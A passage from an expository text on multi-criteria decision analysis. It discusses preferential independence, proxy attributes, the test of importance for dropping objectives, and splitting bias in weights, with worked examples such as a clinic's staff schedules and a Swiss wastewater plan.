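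A shorter tree also has drawbacks. If the analyst replaces noise, habitat loss and river pollution with "environmental impact", the set is smaller and nominally just as complete, but it is unclear how to score a motorway on it. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues find no clear rule for when an extensive tree is better than a concise one. In practice, deciding which consequences are important enough to measure separately already requires a judgement about values.

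Removing a redundant attribute should be safer, since other attributes should still cover what it measured. Woodward-Clyde had an attribute for its ability to attract investment from its shareholders, who were all senior staff. The committee dropped it after concluding that retained earnings already showed whether shareholders would want to invest, and that pay showed whether they could afford to. But Keeney reports that the committee based this judgment on the policy at the time. If the policy on shares had changed, the remaining attributes might no longer have covered the firm's ability to attract investment, and only someone who knew the committee's reasoning would have noticed.

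### Preferential independence

The exact counterpart of "decomposable" is preferential independence, the condition for adding up scores. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, states this condition for pairs of attributes. The client's preferences between combinations of the two must not depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes. For example, the house-buyer must be willing to pay the same amount for 100 extra square feet in Zone A as in Zone C.

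An additive model cannot represent anyone whose preferences break this rule. Suppose options *a* and *b* are level on attributes 3 to *n*. Those attributes then contribute the same amount, *C*, to both totals, and the model favours *a* if

$$w_1 v_1(a_1) + w_2 v_2(a_2) + C \;>\; w_1 v_1(b_1) + w_2 v_2(b_2) + C$$

where *a*<sub>1</sub> is the level of option *a* on attribute 1, and so on. *C* cancels, so the model gives the same answer whatever the fixed levels are. If the client's own answer changes with them, no choice of weights and scores will fit.

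*Multi-criteria analysis* gives a simpler example with two attributes. Most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine depends on the dish. An additive model can't represent a diner who prefers white wine with fish and red with beef, because it would have to score white above red to match the first preference and red above white to match the second.

Analysts usually discover this dependence between criteria when they ask for scores and the client replies that "it depends". *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), the British guidance that replaced the manual, advises them to listen for this answer. It can mean that two criteria are the same thing under different names, or that an objective is missing. Morton's house-buyer, who wanted extra space in a cheap house but not in an expensive one, was thinking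 about parties and cleaning, and neither was on her list. Replacing square feet with attributes for entertaining friends and for hours of housework would probably remove much of the dependence. Similarly, the diner cares about how well the wine and the food go together, and the manual's advice to combine two dependent criteria into one amounts to adding that attribute.

The manual offers two other remedies. If the client says that nothing could make up for a very poor score, the analyst can set a minimum level and reject the options below it, and the rest may then satisfy the condition. Otherwise the analyst can use a formula that multiplies as well as adds. Keeney gives the conditions for the best-known one, which applies to decisions under uncertainty:

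$$1 + k\,u(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big[1 + k\,k_i\,u_i(x_i)\big]$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the utility of attribute *i* on a scale from 0 to 1, *k<sub>i</sub>* acts roughly as a weight, and *k* is a constant determined by the *k<sub>i</sub>*. If the *k<sub>i</sub>* add up to less than 1, *k* is positive and a gain on one attribute is worth more when the others are high. If they add up to 1, the formula reduces to the additive one. The multiplicative formula is more flexible, but it would not help the diner. It can make white wine more or less valuable depending on the dish, but it can't make white better than red with fish and worse with beef. When preferences reverse as hers do, finding the missing objective works better than using a more complex formula.

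Preferential independence is easy to confuse with statistical or causal independence, and the confusion can lead an analyst to omit something the client values. Cars with luxurious interiors generally cost more, so the two attributes are correlated. But a buyer can score the interiors without knowing the prices, so the manual rightly counts the attributes as preferentially independent. The 2024 guidance calls for criteria with no causal relationship between them, and implies that an analyst may eliminate a criterion once a causal link is clear. Taken literally, this would allow an analyst to drop comfort from the choice of a car because comfort costs money. A causal link is a good reason to ask whether one criterion is only a means to the other. If the client values both for their own sake, both should stay.

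### Choosing what to measure

Each objective at the bottom of the tree needs an attribute. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) divides attributes into three types. A *natural* attribute measures the objective itself on a scale that people already understand, such as the number of fish killed by a power station. A *constructed* attribute uses a scale designed for the purpose. Examples in the 2024 guidance are Technology Readiness Levels, which grade how close an invention is to practical use, and the NCAP ratings for crash safety. A *proxy* attribute, as in the earlier emissions example, measures something connected with the objective rather than the objective itself.

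Keeney (1976) describes a study that used only proxies. For a doctoral thesis on where to put nuclear power stations along the New England coast, Gros measured each proposal by its cost, the number of people living within fifteen miles, the temperature of the cooling water after use, and the number of generating units. Water temperature presumably stood for harm to marine life. It is far easier to predict than the number of dead fish, but two stations releasing equally warm water would score the same on this measure even if one released it into the open sea and the other over a spawning ground.

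Keeney and Gregory also list five properties of a good attribute. The table gives a plain explanation of each one and an example of how an attribute can lack it.

| Property | What it requires | An attribute that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | A given level describes one clear state of affairs | Woodward-Clyde counted a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and took the average. An average of 2 could mean that everyone had a master's or that half had doctorates and half had only a bachelor's. |
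| Comprehensive | The scale covers all the consequences that belong to the objective, and its built-in value judgements are acceptable | A count of dead fish ignores the ones that survive but can no longer breed, and treats a rare species like a common one. |
| Direct | The scale describes the consequence that people care about | Water temperature, where the concern is marine life |
| Operational | Analysts can get the information, and clients can make trade-offs with it | "Total harm to the ecosystem", if nobody can predict how the loss of one species will affect the others |
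| Understandable | People can see what a level means and explain it to others | Woodward-Clyde divided the number of shares that staff requested by the firm's fees, which meant little to anyone who had forgotten the share price. It later switched to the shares' value in dollars. |

Attributes that are both direct and operational are often hard to find. *Multi-criteria analysis* observes that means are often easier to measure than ends, so a value can appear in the tree and still be left out of the calculation. The manual suggests measuring a car's safety by a consumer magazine's rating of how well the car will protect "you" in a crash. That is closer to the objective than a count of side bars, but it doesn't count the crashes that excellent brakes prevent or the harm to pedestrians. Someone who sees "safety" in the tree may reasonably assume that it includes both.

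Something similar happened at Woodward-Clyde, which had an objective for relevant experience. The firm first measured it by comparing the years of experience its staff had with the years it needed. The committee later decided that what mattered was increasing this experience, so it kept the objective's heading but changed the attribute to the percentage of fees spent on a programme for that purpose. The new figure was presumably easy to obtain, but it measures spending, so a year of useless courses would score as well as a year of good ones at the same price.

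### Why people overweight a proxy

Even a proxy that follows its objective fairly well is difficult to value. To say how much a cut in emissions is worth, the client has to estimate how much illness it would prevent and then decide how much that is worth. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, tested whether people can do this. Each participant made two sets of judgements about pollution controls, one based on the cost of control and the amount of illness, and the other based on cost and the level of emissions. The researchers could then compare the weight each person gave to emissions with the weight implied by that person's views about illness under expected utility theory.

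The comparison depends on a short piece of mathematics. Suppose, for simplicity, that a person's utility for cost *c* and illness *y* is additive, with weights *k<sub>c</sub>* and *k<sub>y</sub>*. If she knows only the level of emissions *e*, she should use the expected utility of the illness that goes with it:

$$u(c,e) = k_c\,u_c(c) + k_y\,\mathrm{E}\big[u_y(y)\mid e\big]$$

In an invented example, illness could range from 0 to 1,000 cases, and a decision maker gives that whole range a weight of 0.6 and the range of costs a weight of 0.4. Going from the highest emissions to the lowest would cut the expected number of cases from 700 to 300. If each case matters equally, that is 0.4 of the range of illness, so the change in emissions is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, less than the 0.4 for cost. If she instead gives emissions the full 0.6 because health matters more than money, she gives them two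 and a half times their proper weight relative to cost, and will pay for controls that she would reject if she knew what they achieved.

Almost all participants overweighted emissions, and in a simulated policy decision the bias led to a substantial loss of expected utility. Fischer and colleagues considered three explanations. People might base their judgements on a best guess about the illness that each level of emissions would cause, or on the worst case, or they might set weights according to how important health and cost seemed in general. The results strongly favoured the last explanation. The same habit makes people ignore ranges when they set weights, and it is harder to correct here because the client can see the range of emissions but not the range of illness those emissions would cause.

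This counts as a lost value even though the participants gave health too much influence, because their model no longer reflected how much they cared about illness and it undervalued whatever else the money could have bought. The obvious remedy is to have specialists estimate the illness and the client weigh it against cost. Marttunen and colleagues mention a similar proposal for environmental decisions, in which experts handle the technical lower levels of the tree and the public gives its preferences only for the higher ones. They add that broad headings also introduce biases, because lay people may not grasp everything that a heading includes.

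### Looking for what is still missing

*Multi-criteria analysis* recommends checking the tree with three questions. Has the team overlooked a major category? Does each category contain everything needed to compare the options? Do the criteria capture the key aspects of the objectives? Answering these takes only a few minutes, but the same people are relying on the same memories. When Bond and colleagues asked students to review their lists, four out of five added nothing. People probably do better when they have something specific to react to.

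One such prompt is a pair of imaginary options that are equal on every attribute in the model. In the manual's example, a drug company is unsure whether medical need deserves its own criterion or whether commercial value already covers it. The managers compare two compounds the company might develop. The compounds cost the same, would earn the same and match on all other criteria, but compound A meets a greater medical need than compound B. If the managers prefer A, they must value something besides the money.

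Any formula that uses only the listed attributes, whether it adds or multiplies them, must give the same value to two options that score the same on all of them. If the client still prefers one, either something she cares about is missing or an attribute is too coarse to show it. This check can therefore find values that the measures fail to capture, as well as objectives that nobody listed. Two houses in Zone B are equal in the buyer's model, so if she prefers the one beside the railway station, her zones are too broad.

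Before adding a new branch to the tree, the analyst has to keep asking why the managers prefer A. The manual lists several possible reasons, including the company's mission of extending human life and a reputation for innovation that helps to attract good scientists. But good scientists may bring in more money later, in which case part of the preference is for profits that the financial criterion left out.

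The larger limitation is that somebody must think of a difference to ask about. A person asked to choose between two houses that are the same in every way they have listed has no basis for preferring either until the analyst adds that one is next to a motorway. The method works well for testing a suspected omission but is much less useful for finding one that nobody suspects.

People can compare the model's ranking with their own unaided ranking without first suspecting a problem. If the model puts House 3 first and the buyer would still rather live in House 2, or is just uneasy about the result, she has a reason to look for a cause. *Multi-criteria analysis* says that a team must explore such gaps before it relies on the model.

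The Joneses' choice of a toaster shows how a model can omit a criterion that matters. In their model, a Tefal came first with 70 points and a Kenwood second with 61. The result surprised them, and they varied the weights on cost and evenness, but the Tefal still looked good. Then Fred and Jane went to see the two toasters. The Tefal was a long-slot model, and Jane hadn't realised how much of her small kitchen it would take up, so they bought the Kenwood. Size had never become a criterion because the magazine had printed no dimensions.

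If the family had added size as a criterion, with the Kenwood scoring 100 and the Tefal 0, a weight of only about 9 per cent would have reversed the result. But Fred had also come to like the Kenwood's warming rack, because his toast goes cold while he reads the newspaper. Raising the rack's weight from 15 per cent to about 23 would have put the Kenwood in front without a new criterion. When a model's result conflicts with the client's intuition, the difference therefore needs explaining, but the cause may be a missing objective, a wrong weight, a wrong score or a mistaken intuition. The Joneses' own reasons suggest that at least two of these causes applied.

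A client's agreement with the model doesn't show that the model is complete, because the client may have forgotten the same things that the model leaves out. The check also depends on how the options are presented. Keeney (1975) describes a study in which Yntema and Klem modelled how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing, using the height of the clouds, the visibility and the fuel that would remain. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations and compared his choices with the model's, and they considered the results satisfactory. This was a fair test of how the model combined its three attributes. But the researchers had fixed all other factors at a standard level, so the pilots' choices could not reveal whether the model also needed to include wind or nearby aircraft. To find a missing attribute, people have to react to the options themselves, as Jane did when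 she looked at the Tefal and found the problem with it, or at least to fuller descriptions than the model contains.

Clients can only speak for themselves, so analysts also ask each stakeholder group to look for its own concern in the tree. The 2024 guidance calls it essential to validate the criteria with experts and stakeholders before anyone scores the options. Where the groups can't attend, the manual suggests reading their policy statements or having team members play their parts. These substitutes will mostly reveal concerns the groups have published or the team already knows about. Even direct consultation misses any group the analyst didn't think to invite.

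Groups may also propose too many objectives. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues note that some stakeholders propose objectives to favour the option they already prefer. Because a self-interested group can still be right that something is missing, the analyst can treat its proposal like any other, by asking why the objective matters and whether the tree already covers it.

The check is weakest where a concern has a label but a poor measure, because a group that sees its concern named in the tree may not check how it is measured. Each group should therefore see the attributes as well as the headings, and ask what would change the number for its concern. For the New England power stations, Gros consulted people who knew the environmentalists' interests rather than the environmentalists themselves. A fisherman looking for his catch among the four attributes would have found the temperature of the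 water, and would have needed to know how that affects fish to tell whether the model included his concern.

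## Deciding which listed objectives to drop

Once every group has checked that the tree includes its concerns, the tree is often too large to use. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2022) describes a 1998 study in which Parnell and colleagues scored 43 ideas for US Air Force systems on 134 attributes. That required 5,762 scores, and the average attribute carried less than 1 per cent of the weight.

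Marttunen and colleagues' 2019 paper on concise hierarchies addresses the contrast between this growth and individuals' tendency to leave half of their objectives off their own lists. Bond's students worked alone on personal decisions, whereas a public decision usually has a facilitator who tries to include many people's interests. The law may require the agency to assess certain impacts. Engineers and ecologists bring long sets of indicators and want all of them in the tree, and stakeholders describe their own field in detail because they know it well. Analysts hesitate to reject anyone's objective, even when they could justify it, and an agency that fears regretting its decision keeps asking for more information.

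A list shaped by these pressures can still have gaps. An objectives tree can have six indicators of river chemistry and none for the smell that reaches the houses next to the treatment works, so an analyst may need to add some objectives and remove others in the same week.

In *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977) say that wanting to include everything is natural in a world where almost everything interacts, but they warn that studies often become more superficial as they become more extensive. A three-hour workshop leaves four and a half minutes per objective if there are forty, and more than twenty if there are eight. They also say that ignoring intangible concerns, such as pain, anxiety or beauty, might seriously distort an analysis. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a bad reason to drop an objective, though probably a common one.

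### The test of importance

Keeney and Raiffa's book gives a better reason for dropping an objective. Under its *test of importance*, the decision maker asks whether leaving the objective out could change the best course of action, and she can drop it if the answer is no. How much she cares about the objective matters only insofar as it affects which course of action is best.

Few analysts seem to use the test, and Marttunen and colleagues suspect this is because it is so hard to answer in one's head. The additive model shows how much the decision maker would have to keep track of. Let *k* be the objective in question, and let scores run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 100. On all the other attributes together, option *a* leads option *b* by

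$$D = \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\,\big[v_i(a) - v_i(b)\big]$$

Suppose *D* is positive, so that *a* wins if she drops *k*. With *k* in the model, the difference between the two totals is

$$V(a) - V(b) = D - w_k\,\big[v_k(b) - v_k(a)\big]$$

This is negative, which puts *b* in front, exactly when

$$w_k\,\big[v_k(b) - v_k(a)\big] > D$$

Dropping objective *k* changes the choice between options *a* and *b* only if *b*'s advantage on *k*, multiplied by the weight *w<sub>k</sub>*, is greater than *D*, *a*'s lead on everything else. With more than two options, *a* is the one that wins without *k*, and the analyst checks it against each of the others. The analyst has to calculate *D* with the original weights, because rescaling the remaining weights would enlarge *D* without enlarging *w<sub>k</sub>*.

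By this test, the house-buyer has to keep character, in spite of its small weight.

Since *b*'s advantage on *k* can't be more than 1, an objective whose weight is smaller than *D* cannot change the choice, whatever the options score on it. So an analyst who can put an upper limit on the weight can sometimes drop the objective before paying to measure it. If dropping *k* does change the choice, the client's loss, judged by her own full model, is *w<sub>k</sub>*[*v<sub>k</sub>*(*b*) − *v<sub>k</sub>*(*a*)] − *D*, which is always less than *w<sub>k</sub>*.

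Both of these guarantees apply to one objective at a time. Suppose one option leads another by 0.06 in the full model. Less noise contributes 0.04 to that lead and easier parking another 0.04, while everything else favours the other option by 0.02. The analyst can drop either noise or parking and the first option still leads by 0.02, but if the analyst drops both, the other option wins. Someone cutting a list from forty objectives to ten should therefore test the thirty dropped objectives together, by adding up the advantages on all of them and comparing the sum with the lead on the ten that remain.

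### Three schedules for a clinic

In an invented example of the test, a clinic manager choosing between three staff schedules scores them on waiting time (weight 0.55), monthly overtime cost (0.40) and the number of patients per 1,000 who miss care because they have no transport (0.05). In the table, the scores are in brackets, and the last column uses the original weights.

| Schedule | Wait (days) | Overtime cost a month | Patients per 1,000 who miss care | Value, all three | Value without transport |
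|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (1.00) | $100,000 (0.00) | 42 (0.00) | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| B | 16 (0.70) | $76,000 (0.60) | 40 (1.00) | **0.675** | **0.625** |
| C | 30 (0.00) | $60,000 (1.00) | 41 (0.50) | 0.425 | 0.400 |

B comes first with or without transport. On waiting and cost alone, it beats A, the next best schedule, by 0.075. Transport has a weight of only 0.05, so even if A had been the best schedule for transport and B the worst, B would still have won by 0.625 to 0.600. The manager could have worked this out without knowing how each schedule scored on transport, as long as she knew that the figures lay between 40 and 42. B is also the best schedule for transport, so a patients' group that gave transport far more weight would choose it too.

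The manager can safely drop transport from this choice, but it is still not a minor problem. Under every schedule, at least 40 patients in 1,000 miss care because they can't get to the clinic. The weight of 0.05 covers only the difference between 42 and 40 patients. At that weight, the clinic would pay $5,000 a month in overtime, or accept about 1.8 more days of waiting, to prevent two patients in every 1,000 from missing care. If each of the 42 patients counts equally, preventing all of them from missing care would be worth 21 times as much, or 1.05 on the same scale. That is more than the full ranges of waiting time and overtime combined, so a fourth schedule that got many more of these patients to the clinic could make transport the deciding objective.

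### Cheaper ways to screen a long list

The full test requires scores and weights for every objective, which is the work the analyst hoped to avoid, so Marttunen and colleagues suggest several approximations.

One of them, *relevancy analysis*, multiplies an objective's general importance by its range, which is the difference between its best and worst cases. Someone who knows the subject answers five questions about each objective. The first three are about the values attached to it (a nationally recognised recreation area, for example), any laws that protect it, and how easily small changes harm it. The fourth is how important it is to improve the objective or stop it from getting worse, and the fifth is how large its range is. Importance and range are each scored 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1.00, and their product is the relevancy. A relevancy of 0.15 or less counts as low, and one above 0.6 counts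 as very high.

People tend to confuse importance with range when they set weights, so it helps to ask about each separately. The analyst can do this early, using rough guesses about the options, before making detailed predictions. But relevancy only approximates a weight, and the test of importance also depends on how close the leading options are, because a low-relevancy objective can still decide a near tie.

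The range can also mislead, because it includes options that are unlikely to be chosen. At the clinic, waits range from 10 to 30 days only because of Schedule C, which is one of those options. Waits under the two serious options differ by six days.

Marttunen and colleagues suggest making the range easier to judge by comparing the options' effects with those of other human activities. In a decision about sewage, the analyst might compare them with the effects of nutrients that run off local farms. This gives a sense of scale, but almost any effect looks small against a large enough background. A difference of two patients in 1,000 also sounds small, but in a service with 50,000 patients it is 100 people. The analyst needs to know how the client would trade that difference against the differences on the other attributes.

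A second approximation is to look for objectives on which the options' scores rise and fall together. Marttunen and colleagues give three explanations for a strong positive correlation. The objectives may overlap, as a lake's ecological quality and its water quality do. One may be a means to the other, as reducing the phosphorus load is to reducing algal growth. Or they may share a cause, as when badly repaired sewers cause both groundwater pollution and pipe failures. The first two are reasons to consider removing an objective. The third is not, because the two objectives measure separate harms.

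Removing an objective can be a mistake even when it overlaps with another. Suppose one design is best on four objectives that always rise and fall together, each with a weight of 0.15, and a second design is best on cost, with a weight of 0.40. The first design wins by 0.60 to 0.40. If the analyst removes two of the four as duplicates, the second wins by 0.40 to 0.30. The shorter model is wrong if the four objectives measured separate benefits, but the longer one may be wrong if they measured the same benefit four times. The analyst can't tell which is true from the correlation alone. People also often give a merged objective less weight than they gave its parts combined.

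A strong negative correlation between two objectives is a reason to keep both, at least if both are relevant. Options that do well on one do badly on the other, so the weights on those two may well determine the result.

A third approach is to set an objective's weight to zero and see whether the ranking of options changes. Marttunen and colleagues started by giving every objective the same weight. They then changed one weight at a time, first to 0 and then to 0.25, and checked whether the leading options changed places. They chose 0.25 because the highest weight in most of the 61 hierarchies they had reviewed earlier was between 0.1 and 0.25. This approach comes closest to the test of importance because it directly shows the effect on the ranking. Its weakness is that it starts from equal weights, and few real stakeholders value every objective equally.

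### Removing six objectives from a Swiss wastewater plan

Marttunen and colleagues tried these methods on a planning project near Zürich that ran from 2010 to 2014. Three wastewater treatment plants there were close to capacity, and ten stakeholders helped evaluate thirteen options on nineteen objectives. After the project ended, the researchers went back to the data and picked six objectives for removal. The table shows how they rated each one.

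| Objective removed | Relevancy | Sensitivity of the ranking to its weight |
|---|---|---|
| High quality of management and operations | Low | Low |
| Low contamination of groundwater from sewers | Low | Low |
| Few unnecessary roadworks | Low | Moderate |
| Low yearly increase in costs | Low | Moderate |
| Little space needed on users' property | Moderate | Low |
| Efficient use of electricity | Moderate | Low |

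They then recalculated the results with each stakeholder's own weights. The top option stayed the same for nine of the ten stakeholders. For the tenth, the first and second options swapped places. The third and fourth options swapped for two of the nine, and the top three did not change for the other seven.

This result is encouraging, since the tree had lost almost a third of its objectives. An analyst should still run the test for each stakeholder separately, because an average over the ten could have hidden the one whose first choice changed. A count of changed first choices also doesn't measure how much anyone lost. If that stakeholder's top two options were nearly tied in the full model, the change hardly matters to them.

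The methods sometimes gave conflicting results about what to remove. A diagram of means and ends suggested that structural failures of the drains might be only a means objective, but relevancy analysis put it in the highest class. Electricity use correlated negatively with most other objectives, and almost perfectly with infections from indirect contact with wastewater, which would normally be a reason to keep it. The yearly increase in costs was one of the three objectives whose weights most affected the ranking, and changing its weight could move the leading option to second place. The researchers removed it anyway because of its low relevancy. They concede that it was difficult to decide from the statistics alone what to exclude.

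Marttunen and colleagues give the project's two groundwater objectives as examples of objectives that a team might leave out despite their high general importance. Both were measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For nutrients leaking from sewers, the worst option scored 0.75 and the best 0.78. For biocides, every option scored 1, so that objective could not affect the ranking. (They label the sewer objective's relevancy as low when they remove it, but on their own scale, high importance and a low range would give moderate relevancy.) Someone who saw only the shortened tree might think the planners had little interest in groundwater, when all thirteen options protected it about equally well.

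This case offers only limited evidence. It was retrospective, and no stakeholder helped decide what to remove. A single water engineer answered the relevancy questions, and Marttunen and colleagues call the analysis highly subjective. The engineer also found the questions less suited to technical objectives, such as the quality of management, than to environmental ones. Asking five questions about each of nineteen objectives requires 95 answers, which the researchers admit could take more work than a shorter tree would save. They suggest a version with two questions, one on importance and one on range.

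The second case in the paper, from western Finland, ranks 48 watersheds by how much new peat extraction might harm their waters. Relevancy analysis put eleven of the sixteen objectives in the highest class and two, flood risk and waterfowl hunting, in the lowest. The original team had dropped the same two early on. However, the consultant who answered the questions had worked on the original study, so the match is not independent confirmation.

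Marttunen and colleagues think their results were so stable because most of the objectives were positively correlated. In the Swiss case, 59 pairs of objectives had a correlation above 0.4, and only 20 had a comparably strong negative one. This was partly because the planners had combined many separate measures into broad strategies, so some options did well on several objectives at once and others did badly on all of them. When options are less neatly bundled, dropping objectives will probably change the results more.

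### When an omission costs most

Researchers can study omissions more systematically by simulation. They invent a decision maker whose complete preferences they know, leave something out of her model, and compare the model's ranking of the options with the correct one. Stewart (1996) used this method to test the effects of missing criteria, overlapping criteria and inconsistent answers. No option was worse than another in every respect, so every choice involved trade-offs. Additive models still recovered the correct ranking well if the faults were moderate and the analyst modelled carefully enough how the value of an improvement changes along each scale.

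*Comparing the predictive validity of alternatively assessed multi-attribute preference models* (1996) combined missing attributes with errors in people's answers, and found that the quality of the predictions depended on how the analyst elicited preferences. Leaving out an attribute can also distort the answers. In choice experiments, the amount people will pay for one feature changes with the other features the experimenter includes. For example, a house-buyer who sees prices but no locations may assume that the cheap houses are far from the centre, and her weight on price will then include some of her dislike of a long journey.

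*Assessing the impact of criteria removal on Multi-Criteria Decision-Making stability* (Więckowski, Kołodziejczyk and Sałabun, 2025), a more recent simulation study, removes the least important criteria one after another to test how stable four ranking methods are. Most clients would probably cut a list in the same order. That order is a reasonable default, though it would have misled the house-buyer.

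A short calculation gives a sense of when an omission is likely to matter. Take two options, and compare them first on the attributes that stay in the model and then on those that the analyst drops. Let *s* be the typical size of the weighted difference on the dropped attributes, as a fraction of the typical difference on the others, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the two differences. If both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance that dropping the attributes changes the choice is

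$$P(\text{choice changes}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{1+s\rho}\right)$$

as long as 1 + *sρ* is positive. Some values are:

| Size of the dropped part (*s*) | Pulls the same way (*ρ* = 0.6) | Unrelated (*ρ* = 0) | Pulls the other way (*ρ* = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 25% | 35% |

Dropping a small part of the objectives rarely changes the choice, and that part's correlation with the rest makes little difference. When the dropped part is as large as the rest, a negative correlation more than doubles the risk of changing the choice compared with a positive one. The mistakes also tend to be worse when a large dropped part is negatively correlated with the rest, because the rejected option may have been much better overall.

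Dropping objectives is probably riskier in the final stage of a decision than an average from such a calculation would suggest, because real options are not random draws. Once a team has rejected the options that are bad at nearly everything, the remaining ones tend to be good at different things, which makes negative correlations more likely. They may also be nearly equal on the main objectives. Marttunen and colleagues mention a case by O'Brien and Brugha in which only two options were left, and these were so similar on many objectives that the analysis shifted to one part of the tree in more detail. An objective that was irrelevant with thirteen options can decide between the last two, so the test is worth repeating when the shortlist changes.

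Leaving something out can improve a choice. *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* gives a mathematical argument that, under predictable conditions, people choosing between two options should expect to do better with less information. Measurement error is one way this can happen. If the clinic's estimates of 40, 41 and 42 could each be wrong by five patients, the transport scores are mostly noise, and including them could change a close decision. The problem here is with the estimates, so better data might make transport worth including again.

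Analysts can treat whether to pay for better data as a decision in its own right. Poh and Horvitz, in *Reasoning about the Value of Decision-Model Refinement*, analyse the expected value of making a model more complete, so that an analyst can work on the extension with the highest expected value. Suppose the clinic's two best schedules were only 0.02 apart on waiting and cost, and there was a one-in-three chance that the second-placed schedule had the full 0.05 advantage on transport. Otherwise, the leader would stay in front. Finding out would be worth, on average, a third of 0.05 − 0.02, or 0.01. At the clinic's weights, that equals $1,000 a month in overtime, so a $6,000 transport survey would pay for itself if the schedule ran for more than six months.

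### Keeping a dropped objective visible

Analysts don't have to remove every objective that fails the test of importance. Marttunen and colleagues say it can be desirable to keep technically irrelevant objectives in the analysis so that stakeholders can easily see that somebody considered them. They also say that with a shorter tree, stakeholders may refuse to accept an exclusion and outsiders may find the result harder to follow. A patients' representative who saw only waiting times and overtime in the clinic's model would have good reason to suspect that nobody had thought about transport.

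Marttunen and colleagues point out that if such an objective is kept, people can give it too much weight because it is important in general. If the transport figures for A and B had been the other way round, this could have changed the clinic's decision, because a weight of just over 7 per cent on transport would have put A first. The manager might have given it that much because missed care is serious, without noticing that she was choosing a schedule for the sake of two patients in 1,000.

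The clinic can avoid this by showing transport in the table of results but leaving it out of the weighting. A note beside the table could record that 40 to 42 patients per 1,000 miss care under all three schedules, that the manager values this difference at 0.05, and that B leads by 0.075 when transport is left out. Anyone who thinks transport deserves more weight can then check whether a higher weight would change the choice. The manager can also use the note to decide when to reconsider leaving transport out, either because fewer than 40 or more than 42 patients per 1,000 would miss care under a new schedule or because the lead has fallen below 0.05.

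Relevancy analysis is another way to do this, because its chart shows importance and range on separate axes. The Swiss stakeholders could have placed groundwater near the top for importance and still agreed that it made little difference to the choice between these options. Stakeholders may find that easier to accept than being asked to call groundwater unimportant.

The dropped objectives that most need this treatment are those a stakeholder asked for and those like missed care, where the options hardly differ but the problem is serious under all of them. Not every dropped objective needs it, and thirty extra rows would bring back much of the clutter the analyst had just removed.

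## How merging, splitting and adding objectives changes their weight

An objective kept in the model can still lose most of its influence, because the weight people give it depends partly on how the analyst divides the list. Suppose an electricity company is choosing between a cheaper plan and one that does less harm to the environment in every respect. A manager divides 100 points between the objectives, giving 59 to cost and 41 to the environment, so the cheaper plan wins. The analyst then splits "environment" into air pollution, warming of the river and loss of land. The manager now gives 49 points to cost and 17 to each of the other three, so the environment has 51 points in total and the cleaner plan wins.

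Neither the plans nor the manager's wishes have changed. Improving all three parts from worst to best is the same as improving "environment" from worst to best, so the three weights should add up to 41. Decision analysts call the increase *splitting bias*. Merging has the opposite effect. If the company had started with four items and merged these three to shorten the list, the environment's weight would have fallen by ten points and the decision would have gone against it, even though "environment" would still be in the tree.

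### Why detail attracts weight

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to assign weights in trees that divided three objectives into three to six attributes. With every weighting technique, people gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts of a tree. The bias was somewhat smaller when the researchers derived the weights from judgements of whole options. The researchers think that spelling out an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to call to mind.

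If that is right, the extra weight isn't always a mistake. A manager who forgot about the river when she gave the environment 41 points would be right to raise the total once she saw it listed. The experiments show that the two answers differ, but not which is closer to what the person wants.

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start by giving every item an equal share and then adjust too little. A simple version of the idea is

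$$\text{stated weight} = \frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,w$$

where *n* is the number of items, *w* is the weight that reflects the person's real preference, and *λ* is how strongly the equal shares pull on her answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The manager's answers fit this formula if *λ* is 0.4 and the environment's real weight is 0.35. With two items, the environment gets 0.20 + 0.21 = 0.41. With four, its three parts together get 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51. Jacobi and Hobbs tested their model on employees of an electric utility, who weighted the environmental and economic attributes of plans to expand the power system. The employees' weights showed a bias of the kind the model predicts.

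People's failure to adjust weights to ranges may also contribute. The warming of the river is only part of the harm that "environment" covers, so it deserves a smaller weight than "environment", but people don't reduce the weight enough.

The effect can be large outside the laboratory. *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis* (Hämäläinen and Alaja, 2008) studied a real decision about regulating a lake and river system, and tried to prevent the bias through instruction and training. Most of the university students avoided it, but nearly all the local residents gave a group of attributes a total weight that grew in proportion to the number of attributes in it.

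### When splitting lowers a weight

Group averages are a poor guide to how often individuals show the bias. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) reports an experiment in which one of two objectives received about half the weight on average when both were whole. When the researchers split that objective into four parts and the other into two, its average share rose to 0.64. This is close to the 0.67 it would have received from people with no preferences, who would weight all six parts equally. Yet one participant gave the same objective 0.77 when whole and 0.79 when split. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn that averages tend towards even weights and do not describe individual behaviour.

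Individuals do show biases, but not always in the same direction. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that dividing an attribute could either raise or lower its weight. Their explanation is that people's numbers mainly express a ranking, and the analyst then rescales those numbers to add up to 1. Pöyhönen gives the example of someone who starts from 10 points for the least important of four attributes and answers 10, 20, 40 and 70. Asked to start from 100 for the most important, the same person may answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The ranking is the same, but the least important attribute gets 7 per cent of the weight in the first case and 21 per cent in the second.

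Some methods use only the ranking, and these can distort weights even when the person is perfectly consistent. One common formula gives the attribute in place *k* the weight

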